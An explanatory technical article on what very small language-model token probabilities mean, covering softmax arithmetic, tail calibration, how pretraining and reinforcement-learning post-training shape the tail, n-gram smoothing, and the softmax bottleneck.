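# Very Small Language Model Probabilities: What They Mean and What Decoding Settings Do to Them

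## What a very small token probability is

A language model is a program that reads text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. To write, the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At any given point, most tokens would make no sense. After "The capital of France is", for example, a handful of tokens have nearly all the probability and the rest share what remains, some with a billionth or less each. These many improbable tokens form the tail of the distribution. "Tail" also refers to improbable whole outputs, such as sentences that a model would almost never write.

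Researchers compute these probabilities directly because estimating them by sampling would be too slow. Someone would need about three billion samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an output of probability $10^{-9}$ even once, but can compute its probability in a single pass through the network. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) computed the probabilities of fixed sentences containing harmful instructions as a proxy for how readily a model would give such instructions.

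### From scores to probabilities

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the arithmetic. The network condenses the text so far into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, and the inner product of the two is that token's raw score, or logit. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

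$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives the log-probability:

$$\log p(v) = z_v - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token in a given context, so the gap between two tokens' logits equals the gap between their log-probabilities. The unit is the nat, and a difference of about 2.3 nats is a factor of ten in probability. A probability of $10^{-9}$ is −20.7 nats, so if the most likely token has a probability of one half (−0.7 nats), the one-in-a-billion token's logit is about 20 lower.

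The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so softmax never returns exactly zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) treats this as a defect for some uses and proposes a replacement, sparsemax, that can return zeros. *Reconciling the Discrete-Continuous Divide* (2021) notes that rescaling the logits can make the softmax distribution more peaked but never sparse. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives softmax as the solution to an optimisation problem that includes an entropy term. The slope of that term becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero, which keeps the solution away from zero. A non-zero probability is therefore no evidence that anything in the training text supported the token, though the size of the probability could be informative.

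Zeros do appear in practice, because of rounding or the way probabilities are recorded. According to *Grokking or Glitching* (2026), a softmax value in standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero once its logit is about 103 below the top one, so a gap of 20 is far too small to cause this. The same formula puts the cutoff for the 16-bit format FP16 near 16.6. A probability of $10^{-9}$ would therefore become zero if stored in FP16, although its logarithm, −20.7, could still be stored. Software also tends to report only the most probable tokens. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) retrieved the top 20 tokens at a step and entered zero for any answer outside them. This was harmless for their yes-or-no questions, but it would discard all the smaller probabilities.

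### Whole outputs

An output usually has many tokens. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole as a product, in which each token's probability depends on the prompt $x$ and on the tokens already written:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and it falls quickly as the text gets longer. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a most likely next word with probability 0.45. If 26 words in a row each have that probability, the probability of the whole sequence is about $10^{-9}$, even though each word was the most likely one at its position.

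Even ordinary text is therefore extremely improbable as an exact string. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) computes the log-probabilities of a set of responses, fixed in advance, under many models. For the eight models it lists, the average log-probabilities on two text collections range from about −55 to −246 nats, which correspond to probabilities of roughly $10^{-24}$ to $10^{-107}$. A probability of $10^{-9}$ can therefore describe a single bizarre token or a sensible sentence of 26 tokens, and samplers that remove improbable tokens affect these two cases differently. Some researchers adjust for length by taking the $T$-th root of the product, which makes long and short outputs comparable but no longer gives the probability of the output occurring.

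### One output under two prompts

Suppose a model gives some output a probability of $10^{-9}$ after prompt A and $10^{-5}$ after prompt B. In the simplest version the output is one token. The log-ratio, the difference between the two log-probabilities, is

$$\log 10^{-5} - \log 10^{-9} = -11.5 + 20.7 = 9.2 \text{ nats},$$

a 10,000-fold rise. The output is still rare under both prompts: after prompt B, 99,999 draws in 100,000 produce something else.

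A difference of 9.2 nats is modest for a long response but large for a single token. Oyama and colleagues also scored their responses with the prompt removed, and for the same eight models, including the prompt raised the log-probability of a response by between 38 and 112 nats on average. For a single token, numerical noise is unlikely to explain a 9.2-nat difference. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that rounding all the linear-layer weights of a 28-layer model to an 8-bit format moved the logits by about one unit at most. If the token's logit moves one unit one way and the normalising constant moves one unit the other, the log-probability shifts by two nats, and the difference between two prompts can shift by four. Rounding on that scale could change the token's probability under either prompt by a factor of about seven without closing the gap.

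The example raises two questions that are easy to run together. Are the two numbers accurate? And could a user ever see the output?

Accuracy is a property of the raw probability, the softmax value before any decoding settings are applied. What a user sees depends on the sampling probability, the chance that the system actually draws the token. Two kinds of setting make these probabilities differ. Temperature divides every logit by a constant before the softmax, which shrinks the tail if the constant is below 1 and enlarges it if the constant is above 1. Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, so a token can have an accurate raw probability of $10^{-5}$ and no chance of appearing. The two probabilities serve different purposes. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that someone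 ranking existing texts wants even bad ones to have non-zero probability, while someone generating text may want only good text to have any.

Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so an output too rare to appear in any test may still reach a user. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, the same range as the example, and warn that large-scale use can turn such events into "eventual certainties". However, they estimate how often a random input makes a given token the model's top token. They always take the top token, so only the input is random. In the A/B example, the prompt is fixed and the token is sampled.

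### Calibration, and why the usual scores miss the tail

For a probability, accuracy means calibration. Take all the answers to which a predictor assigns a confidence of $p$. If the share of them that prove right is also $p$, and this holds for every value of $p$, the predictor is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time: it is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody knows beforehand which answers are the right ones. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

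$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

"Confidence" here means the probability of the most likely token, which is the only probability the ECE uses. Suppose that after prompt A the most likely token has probability 0.7, and a tail token has probability $10^{-9}$ when it should have $10^{-5}$. Correcting this 10,000-fold error lowers the most likely token's probability by at most 0.00001. That token remains the most likely and is correct just as often as before, so the ECE barely changes. Randomly shuffling all the tail probabilities among the tail tokens would not change the ECE at all.

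Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Full-ECE* that this measure is wrong for a system that samples, since any token may come up, and built a version that counts every token's probability. Scoring each token separately was not practical because, in a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared ten times or fewer. So they pooled the tokens into shared bins of equal width. The pooled version still doesn't show whether very small probabilities are calibrated. With ten bins, the lowest covers everything from 0 to 0.1, so predictions of 0.09 far outweigh predictions of $10^{-9}$. Even with 500 bins, the most they tried, the lowest bin extends to 0.002.

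Small probabilities need a criterion of their own, and weather forecasters have one. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define tail calibration for quantities such as rainfall. Part of their condition is that the true chance of exceeding a high threshold, divided by the forecast chance, should approach 1 as the threshold rises. The rest concerns how far the outcome overshoots once it has crossed the threshold, and it has no counterpart for tokens, which lie on no scale. What carries over is the ratio. A language model is tail calibrated if, for very small $q$,

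$$\frac{\Pr(\text{token occurs} \mid \text{model gives it probability } q)}{q} \approx 1.$$

The division matters because the difference between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ is negligible by any ordinary standard, but the first is 10,000 times the second. Allen and colleagues show that standard calibration does not in general imply tail calibration. They build on an earlier result that no proper scoring rule can separate the true distribution from one with a wrong tail. A scoring rule is proper if its expected score is best when the forecaster reports the true distribution. One example is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. When an event does not happen, forecasts of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ earn Brier scores that differ by only about $10^{-10}$.

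*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence that models trained only to predict text are typically calibrated at the next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are often trustworthy. This is good reason to believe a probability of 0.7, but very little reason to believe one of $10^{-9}$.

### What the true number would be

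If a system samples at temperature 1 with no truncation, a raw probability of $10^{-5}$ is, rounding aside, the rate at which it will produce the output. In this sense the probability cannot be wrong. It can be called inaccurate only by comparison with something outside the model.

A base model is trained only to predict text, so its probabilities are about text. Aboulalaâ defines the true probability of a sequence as its relative frequency among all passages of the same length in the language. An ungrammatical sequence therefore has a small but nonzero true probability, because people do write ungrammatical things. A high probability means that a sequence is typical, but it may still be incorrect. In the example, the true probability of the output after prompt B is the share of passages beginning with prompt B that continue with that output.

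Nobody can count that share directly, because a prompt of a hundred words has probably never occurred before. A test has to pool contexts instead, by collecting every case in which the model gave a token a probability of about $10^{-5}$ and counting how many of those tokens came up. Pooling can hide errors that cancel. Allen and colleagues discuss a forecaster who is biased upwards half the time and downwards the other half, but still passes a standard pooled test of calibration. A good overall result at $10^{-5}$ would therefore make the figure for prompt B more credible but would not prove it.

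Frequency in text is also different from frequency in the world. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) illustrate this with a coin biased towards heads. A model of text will reproduce how often people write "heads", including any preference writers have for the word. A model built to guess the outcome correctly should put all its probability on heads, because always guessing the likelier side is right most often. Neither probability is the coin's bias. They argue that one should get the bias by asking the model to state a probability in words.

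Their argument bears hardest on post-trained models, the kind most people use, which have had further training to follow instructions or earn rewards. Here the text yardstick falls away. The example answers used for instruction training come from people or programs trying to be helpful, and they are no sample of the language at large. Reinforcement learning moves further off. In its common form it maximises reward $R$ while penalising distance from the starting model $\pi_0$, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result:

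$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.92 between two outputs changes their relative probability by 9.2 nats, the whole gap in the A/B example. The resulting probability is well defined, but it is not an observed frequency. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds that instruction tuning, which is training of this kind, makes models' outputs less varied but also makes the models fit human writing less well.

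Xie and colleagues still want a post-trained model's confidence in an answer to match how often the answer is right, as do Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. Both groups treat overconfidence as a fault to repair. Wagner and Abend call that a category error, because a model trained to give the best response ought to concentrate its probability on that response. For questions with a right answer, wanting confidence to match accuracy seems reasonable whatever the model was trained to do, since people will use the probability that way. This standard does not help much with very improbable outputs such as an insult in reply to a request for a recipe, because there is no rate at which such a reply would be correct.

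When a prompt specifies a distribution, for instance by asking for a random draw with stated odds, the model's probabilities can be checked against it. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, write that generation probabilities often match such distributions poorly. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved the match substantially in all 12 models they tried, but somewhat weakened other skills, especially arithmetic reasoning.

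## How training sets small probabilities

A base model learns its probabilities by training on a very large collection of text. At each position, training software adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty that depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The procedure doesn't treat tail tokens specially, so the accuracy of their probabilities depends on how much the penalty changes when those probabilities are wrong.

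### The loss on one token

The penalty is the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the observed token $y$:

$$L = -\ln p(y)$$

When a token occurs, the loss is 0.7 nats if the model gave it probability 0.5 and 20.7 nats if the model gave it probability $10^{-9}$. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Hewitt and colleagues describe two ways to keep the loss low on unfamiliar text. A model can learn which tokens are impossible in each context, which is hard because language is complex, or it can hedge by putting some probability on every token. They suggest that common practice favours hedging. Developers often run through the training text only once, so nearly every update comes from text that is new to the model.

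Cross-entropy training can produce small probabilities that are calibrated across a group of contexts but wrong in every one of them. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 equally common contexts. In 99 of them, a token has a true probability of $10^{-9}$, and in the other it has a true probability of $10^{-5}$. The model's average loss is lowest if it gives the token the average probability, about $10^{-7}$, in all 100 contexts. This is a hundred times too high in 99 contexts and a hundred times too low in the other, but it matches the token's overall frequency of about once in ten million.

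Training reaches the probabilities through the logits, so the quantity to look at is the slope of the loss with respect to a logit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p(v) - 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is the observed token} \\ p(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each update pushes the logits against this slope. A token with a predicted probability of $10^{-6}$ gets a downward push of $10^{-6}$ when it does not occur and an upward push of almost 1 when it does. If it occurs once in a million times, the pushes cancel on average. If the model instead predicts $10^{-5}$, ten times too high, the average net push is about $9 \times 10^{-6}$ downwards. A common token that the model predicts with probability 0.6 but that occurs half the time gets an average net push of 0.1 downwards, which is about 11,000 times as strong.

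The training signal for a rare token is also very uneven. Almost all the evidence that the token is possible comes when it appears, about once per million such contexts, and training raises its logit sharply. The rest of the time, training lowers the logit very slightly. The same weights also produce the logits of other tokens in other contexts, and the much larger updates from those contexts can easily change the rare token's logit as a side effect.

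### What a wrong tail costs

The price of an error can be worked out exactly. Let a token's true probability be $p$, let the model say $\alpha p$, and let the other tokens share the remainder in the right proportions. The average loss then rises by

$$p \ln\frac{p}{\alpha p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\alpha p}$$

The left-hand term is $-p\ln\alpha$. For small probabilities, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ and $\ln(1-\alpha p) \approx -\alpha p$, so the right-hand term is about $(\alpha - 1)p$. The total is

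$$\Delta L \approx p\,(\alpha - 1 - \ln \alpha)$$

The bracket is zero when $\alpha = 1$ and positive otherwise. Since it is multiplied by $p$, the same tenfold error adds a thousandth as much to the loss when the token is a thousand times rarer.

| What the model misjudges | True probability | Model's probability | Extra loss per prediction (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, ten times too high | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
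| One token, ten times too low | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| One token, 10,000 times too high | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| One token, 10,000 times too low | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-9}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| The whole tail, twice too high | 1% | 2% | 0.003 |

The last row applies the same formula to the whole tail, treated as a single block. Doubling the tail's total probability raises the loss more than 450 times as much as a tenfold error on a one-in-a-million token. Training therefore constrains the tail's total probability far more tightly than the probability of any single token in it.

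Errors on many tokens do add up, though. Suppose 10,000 tokens each have a true probability of $10^{-6}$, 1% in all, and the model gives half of them $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ and the other half $10^{-7}$. The total is still 1%, but the loss rises by 0.008 nats, more than it would if the model doubled every probability in the tail. Training therefore pushes the model to learn broad patterns within the tail, such as which kinds of word are less implausible than others. Missing an exception that concerns one token in one context has very little effect on the loss.

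*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for the point about totals. Suppose we multiply the probability of every output above some threshold by a factor $s$, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ has the same size as the gap between the model's total probability for the outputs above the threshold and their true total. If there is a gap, some change in $s$ would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change should not finish training with a large gap. The remaining outputs are the tail, and because the two totals sum to one, the tail's total is right whenever the other total is.

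This guarantee is limited. Kalai and colleagues point out that a uniform distribution over all outputs also has no gap, though it contains no knowledge of the language. The slope is also smaller for groups of tokens with less probability. If a group should have a millionth of the probability and the model gives it twice that, the slope is only a millionth, and training may well stop before correcting the error.

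### Unseen words in n-gram models

Older language models made the problem visible because they worked by counting. An n-gram model predicts a word from the $n-1$ words before it. Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, give the basic estimate:

$$q(x \mid \text{history}) = \frac{\#(\text{history}, x)}{\#(\text{history})}$$

Any continuation absent from the training text gets a probability of exactly zero, and so does every text that contains it. Most of these zeros arise only because the sample is too small. Shakespeare's works have about 885,000 words and a vocabulary of about 29,000, which allows some 845 million word pairs, so at most about one in a thousand possible pairs can occur in them.

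Smoothing moves some probability from observed outcomes to unobserved ones. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) traces the idea to Laplace's "add one" rule of 1814, which raises every count by one, including the zeros. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a history might occur 1,000 times and be followed by 150 different words, one of them 600 times. Adding one cuts that word's probability from 60% to 1.2% and gives about 98% of the total to words that never followed the history. The rule bases the size of the tail on the size of the vocabulary, which is unrelated to this history.

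I. J. Good published a better estimate in 1953, which he credited in part to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the total probability of everything unseen is the share of the sample that consists of items seen exactly once:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of items that occur once and $N$ is the sample size. A word removed from the sample is missing from the rest only if it occurred once, so $n_1/N$ is how often a drawn word is new. If 60 of the 150 words in the example occur once, the unseen words should get 6% of the probability in total.

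The method also adjusts the counts of words that did occur. A word seen $r$ times counts as if it had occurred

$$r^* = (r+1)\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

times. With 60 words seen once and 20 seen twice, each word seen once counts for only 0.67 occurrences. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* warns that the formula breaks down when no word has a particular count, so the $n_r$ themselves usually need smoothing.

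Good-Turing estimates the total probability of unseen words but not each word's share, just as the loss constrains the total more than the individual entries. In the example, 6% spread evenly over 49,850 unseen words is about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ each, though a few of those words would make good sense and most would not. Practitioners divided the total using shorter histories, so a word that had never followed "the old wooden" could still receive probability based on the times it had followed "wooden". Jelinek-Mercer smoothing mixes the estimate from the full history with the estimate from a history one word shorter, and repeats this down to single words. Katz smoothing gives the freed mass to unseen continuations in proportion to their probability after the shorter history. Kneser-Ney smoothing, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call a popular advanced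 method, likewise discounts observed counts to free up mass for unseen ones. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* explains that nobody uses Good-Turing alone for n-grams because it does not mix in estimates from shorter histories.

The classic theoretical guarantees for Good-Turing assume independent draws, but each word of a text depends on the words before it. *Just Wing It* (2024) notes that earlier extensions to Markov sequences, in which each item depends on the one before, needed restrictive conditions, and it develops an estimator for such sequences. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) explains that the estimate needs a small relative error because n-gram models score sentences by log-likelihood, and a tenfold underestimate lowers that score by 2.3 nats however small the probability is.

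More data shrinks the unseen mass, but slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* derives the rate for data in which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\gamma}$. After $m$ draws, the expected share of items seen exactly once falls in proportion to $m^{1/\gamma - 1}$. For a collection of code, the measured $\gamma$ was about 1.5, so a thousand times more code cuts the share tenfold. For a collection of stories, $\gamma$ was about 1.11, and the same reduction would take roughly ten billion times more text. The formula assumes an endless supply of new items, but a model's token vocabulary is finite, so to apply the formula to large models, the paper assumes that the concepts in text have an equally heavy tail. That seems plausible, since tokens can always combine in new ways.

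Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. When a model has no information about someone's birthday, the calibrated answer gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Almost all of the probability then goes to wrong dates, even though the probability of each date is calibrated.

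### Neural models as smoothed distributions

Some neural models are trained with label smoothing, which adds a term to the loss that pulls every prediction towards the uniform distribution. It is particularly common in machine translation. Malagutti and colleagues prove that for an n-gram model, label smoothing is equivalent to adding a constant to every count, so it sets a minimum probability for every token. If the added term has a weight of 0.1 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the ideal solution gives every token at least $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, and a probability of $10^{-9}$ from such a model could only be a fitting error.

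For models without that extra term, Hewitt and colleagues propose that ordinary training has a similar effect. In each context, they treat the model's distribution as a mixture:

$$P_\theta(x) = \lambda\, P^*(x) + (1-\lambda)\, Q(x)$$

$P^*$ is the true distribution, which gives many tokens exactly zero, and $Q$ is a smoothing distribution. Three assumptions limit the smoothing. First, $Q$ is nearly uniform, with each token's share between $(1-\delta)/|V|$ and $(1+\delta)/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $\delta$ is a constant. Second, $\lambda$, the weight on $P^*$, never falls below some value near 1, such as 0.8. Third, contexts get less smoothing when the true distribution has higher entropy $h$, meaning that many continuations are plausible, so that a token with no true probability never gets more than a constant times $e^{-h}$.

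They call this last assumption probably the most tenuous, since it amounts to saying that models' estimates are better in high-entropy contexts. They defend it partly by analogy with an n-gram model, which needs at least $k$ training examples to estimate that $k$ continuations are equally likely. They add that the training data has an enormous number of examples of the highest-entropy contexts, such as a text that begins with "The". This argument works for "The" but is less convincing for an obscure context, where a model spreads its probability widely because its training data contained almost nothing similar.

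With $\lambda = 0.8$, 50,000 tokens and a negligible $\delta$, the mixture gives a token that is impossible under the true distribution a probability of at most $0.2/50{,}000 = 4 \times 10^{-6}$. In the example of two prompts, the output's probability of $10^{-5}$ after prompt B is above that ceiling, so the token must be possible under the true distribution there. Its probability of $10^{-9}$ after prompt A is far below the ceiling, so we can't tell from it whether the token is possible there. But because every token gets its share of $Q$, a single token at $10^{-9}$ means that the smoothing weight after prompt A is at most about 0.00005, far below 0.2.

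Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the effect on generated text with a 5-gram model. The model generated locally coherent text without smoothing, but with uniform smoothing its output became nonsense as soon as it sampled a word that had never followed the preceding four. The new history was then also unseen, so the next word was drawn from the smoothing distribution alone. They use this result to argue for removing the tail before sampling, and they base their epsilon- and eta-sampling rules on it.

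Unlike a 5-gram model, however, a neural network can learn that "home" may appear where it has seen "house", as Hewitt and colleagues themselves note. Similar contexts produce similar vectors and therefore similar logits for every token, so evidence about a rare token accumulates over many related contexts even if none recurs exactly. The resulting smoothing should resemble Jelinek-Mercer or Katz more than "add one", giving an unseen but sensible word much more probability than an absurd one. Malagutti and colleagues offer modest support for this kind of smoothing. They turned several n-gram smoothing methods into extra loss terms for neural models, and some of these did better than label smoothing on two small datasets.

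The uniform version also implies that the probabilities of tokens with no true support differ by a factor of at most $(1+\delta)/(1-\delta)$, which is 3 if $\delta$ is 0.5. Such a narrow range looks unlikely for a trained network. If the probabilities of implausible tokens span several powers of ten, the explanation must be either real differences in $P^*$ or smoothing that is far from uniform. Hewitt and colleagues call their assumption idealised, and it seems most useful for describing contexts so strange that no similar ones can help the model estimate probabilities.

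Comparing this token with other tail tokens helps test which of the two accounts explains its 9.2-nat rise between prompts. If only the amount of uniform smoothing had changed, the probability of every unsupported token would have risen by about the same factor. If unrelated tail tokens barely changed while this one became 10,000 times more likely, the model has learned something specific about it. What the model learned may still be wrong, because it also learns which contexts to treat as similar, and the limited length of its vectors (the "softmax bottleneck") forces the probabilities of some tokens to move together.

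### What post-training does to the tail

Post-training often replaces cross-entropy with another objective, which removes the pressure towards correct totals. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of sampled outputs that earn high rewards and lowers the probability of the rest. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual form, which penalizes moving away from the starting model, as redistributing probability within the distribution that pretraining produced. Sampling gives another reason to expect this. A training run that draws ten million outputs from the same prompt has about a 1% chance of drawing a particular output whose probability is $10^{-9}$, so a reward for that output would almost never affect training.

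Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured the redistribution token by token. On competition mathematics, they compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with those of two versions trained further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The distribution stayed almost the same at more than 83% of positions after training with a method called DAPO, and at more than 98% after training with a more conservative one called SimpleRL. Where the distributions clearly differed, the new top token had usually been among the base model's top three. At those positions, only about 5% of the new top tokens under DAPO had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none did under SimpleRL. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the distribution at many more positions.

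These results show that reinforcement learning rarely makes an improbable token the most likely one, but they provide little evidence about probabilities of $10^{-5}$ or below. The main comparisons use distributions with the tail removed. The pattern also held with estimates of the full distributions, but small probabilities barely affect the measure of difference. A token that rises from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$ adds about 0.000003 to it, while Meng and colleagues count a position as clearly different above 0.1.

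Training can change the probability of a whole output much more than that of a single token. In one experiment, Meng and colleagues let the base model write and replaced its choices with those of the SimpleRL model at the positions where the two disagreed most. Replacing about 38 tokens per response, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%. Suppose training had raised the probability of each of 38 such tokens from 0.1 to 0.5. The response's log-probability would rise by 61 nats, multiplying its probability by more than $10^{26}$, even though none of those tokens was ever in the tail.

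Penalties do reach the tail, through the softmax. When training penalises a token, the slope given earlier changes sign: the token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its current probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the result the squeezing effect. Take a context where three tokens have probabilities close to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let the training penalise some token in the tail with a small step of size $\eta$. The top token's logit rises by $0.7\eta$, while those of the remaining tail tokens hardly move. But the normalising term rises by $0.54\eta$ (the sum of the squared probabilities), and it counts against everyone. The changes in log-probability are:

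- top token: $+0.16\eta$
- second token: $-0.34\eta$
- third token: $-0.44\eta$
- tail tokens that nobody penalised: $-0.54\eta$

With $\eta = 0.1$, forty such steps would lower the probabilities of the other tail tokens at least eightfold. In this simplified case, those probabilities all fall by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But the factor depends on how concentrated the distribution already was in that context, so the same training could shift a token's probability by different factors after two prompts and change the log-ratio between the token's two probabilities.

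*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and so penalises some text that the model would hardly ever write. The paper reproduces the squeezing effect in a simple classifier that involves no language, which supports the view that the softmax causes it. *SPS* (2026) reports the same effect in reinforcement learning. Real training mixes rewards with penalties and changes shared weights instead of separate logits, so the calculation above predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

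Two findings are what one would expect if the tail had fallen below human frequencies, though neither isolates the very small probabilities. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the distribution of each response's first token fell steadily throughout training against a reward model, a program that scores responses. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports that models fit human writing less well after instruction tuning. This loss of fit was greater for larger models in the Qwen2.5 family, but the pattern did not hold across families.

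Reinforcement learning recipes also differ in how they treat rare tokens that get sampled. A rare token's slope is close to 1 in size, compared with nearly 0 for a token the model was confident in, so it produces a larger update. The token comes from the model's own sampling, not from human text as in pretraining, and the reward for the whole response applies to it whether or not it helped. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) reviews findings that these large updates can overwhelm those for common tokens and destabilise training. Some developers therefore shrink them, while others protect rare tokens to keep the model exploring.

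*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes very unlikely tokens from the training objective to limit numerical errors. Reinforcement learning systems usually sample with fast software and compute updates with more precise software, and the two produce slightly different logits. If no logit differs by more than $\epsilon$, the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ differs by at most about $2\epsilon(1-p)$, a bound that is largest for rare tokens. The errors don't average out, because the rare tokens that get sampled tend to be those whose probability the fast software overestimated. The method drops every token whose probability is below about $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$ of the top token's. If the top token has a probability of one half, a token at $10^{-5}$ stays in the objective, while one at $10^{-9}$ is dropped. The dropped token's probability after training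 depends on how updates for other tokens change the weights they share.

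## What the output layer adds to small probabilities

A language model computes all its logits in a given context from one vector, called the hidden state. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 XL, for example, computes 50,257 logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, from a hidden state of 1,600 numbers. Because the hidden state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, small probabilities can be wrong even when the training text contained plenty of evidence about them.

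### The softmax bottleneck

Let $d$ be the length of the hidden state and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The output matrix $W$ has $V$ rows, one vector of length $d$ for each token. Setting the hidden states from $n$ contexts side by side gives a $d \times n$ matrix $H$, and the product $WH$ is a table of logits with a row for each token and a column for each context. Every column of this table is a mixture of the same $d$ columns of $W$, so the table's rank, the number of independent columns it contains, cannot exceed $d$. To turn logits into log-probabilities, softmax subtracts one number from each whole column, which adds at most one to the rank:

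$$\operatorname{rank}(\log P) \le d + 1$$

If the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank than the output layer can produce, the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context, however well it is trained. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved this and conjectured that the table for natural language has a high rank.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the limit with a model that has a hidden size of 1 and three tokens, whose vectors are the single numbers 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. If the hidden state $h$ is 2.55, the tokens' probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Token 2's log-probability minus token 1's is always $0.16h$, and token 2's minus token 3's is always $0.42h$, so setting one gap also sets the other. Token 1 can never be the most likely, because its number lies between the other two.

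This small model can produce an error as large as the gap in the example of two prompts. Suppose that in some context the true probabilities are 0.00035 for token 1 and 0.00001 for token 3, and token 2 has the rest. The loss is lowest at $h \approx 49.3$, where token 1 gets 0.00038, which is nearly right, but token 3 gets about $10^{-9}$, which is 10,000 times too low. Correcting token 3 would require $h \approx 27.4$, but token 1 would then get about 0.012, roughly 35 times too much, and the extra loss would be more than 100 times as large. A hidden state with thousands of numbers allows much better compromises. Training still weights each error by the token's true probability, however, so the rarest tokens tend to have the largest relative errors.

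The order of the tokens is also constrained. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, use the fact that a $V \times d$ matrix can produce at most on the order of $V^{2d}$ rankings of the vocabulary. For Pythia 70M, a small research model with 50,304 tokens and a hidden size of 512, that is about $10^{4{,}800}$ rankings out of more than $10^{214{,}000}$. They took 100 full rankings from one checkpoint of this model and found that it could produce none of them after one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The model therefore almost certainly cannot produce the true order of all 50,304 tokens in any given context, although many of the misplacements may be between tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Short lists of top tokens are much less restricted.

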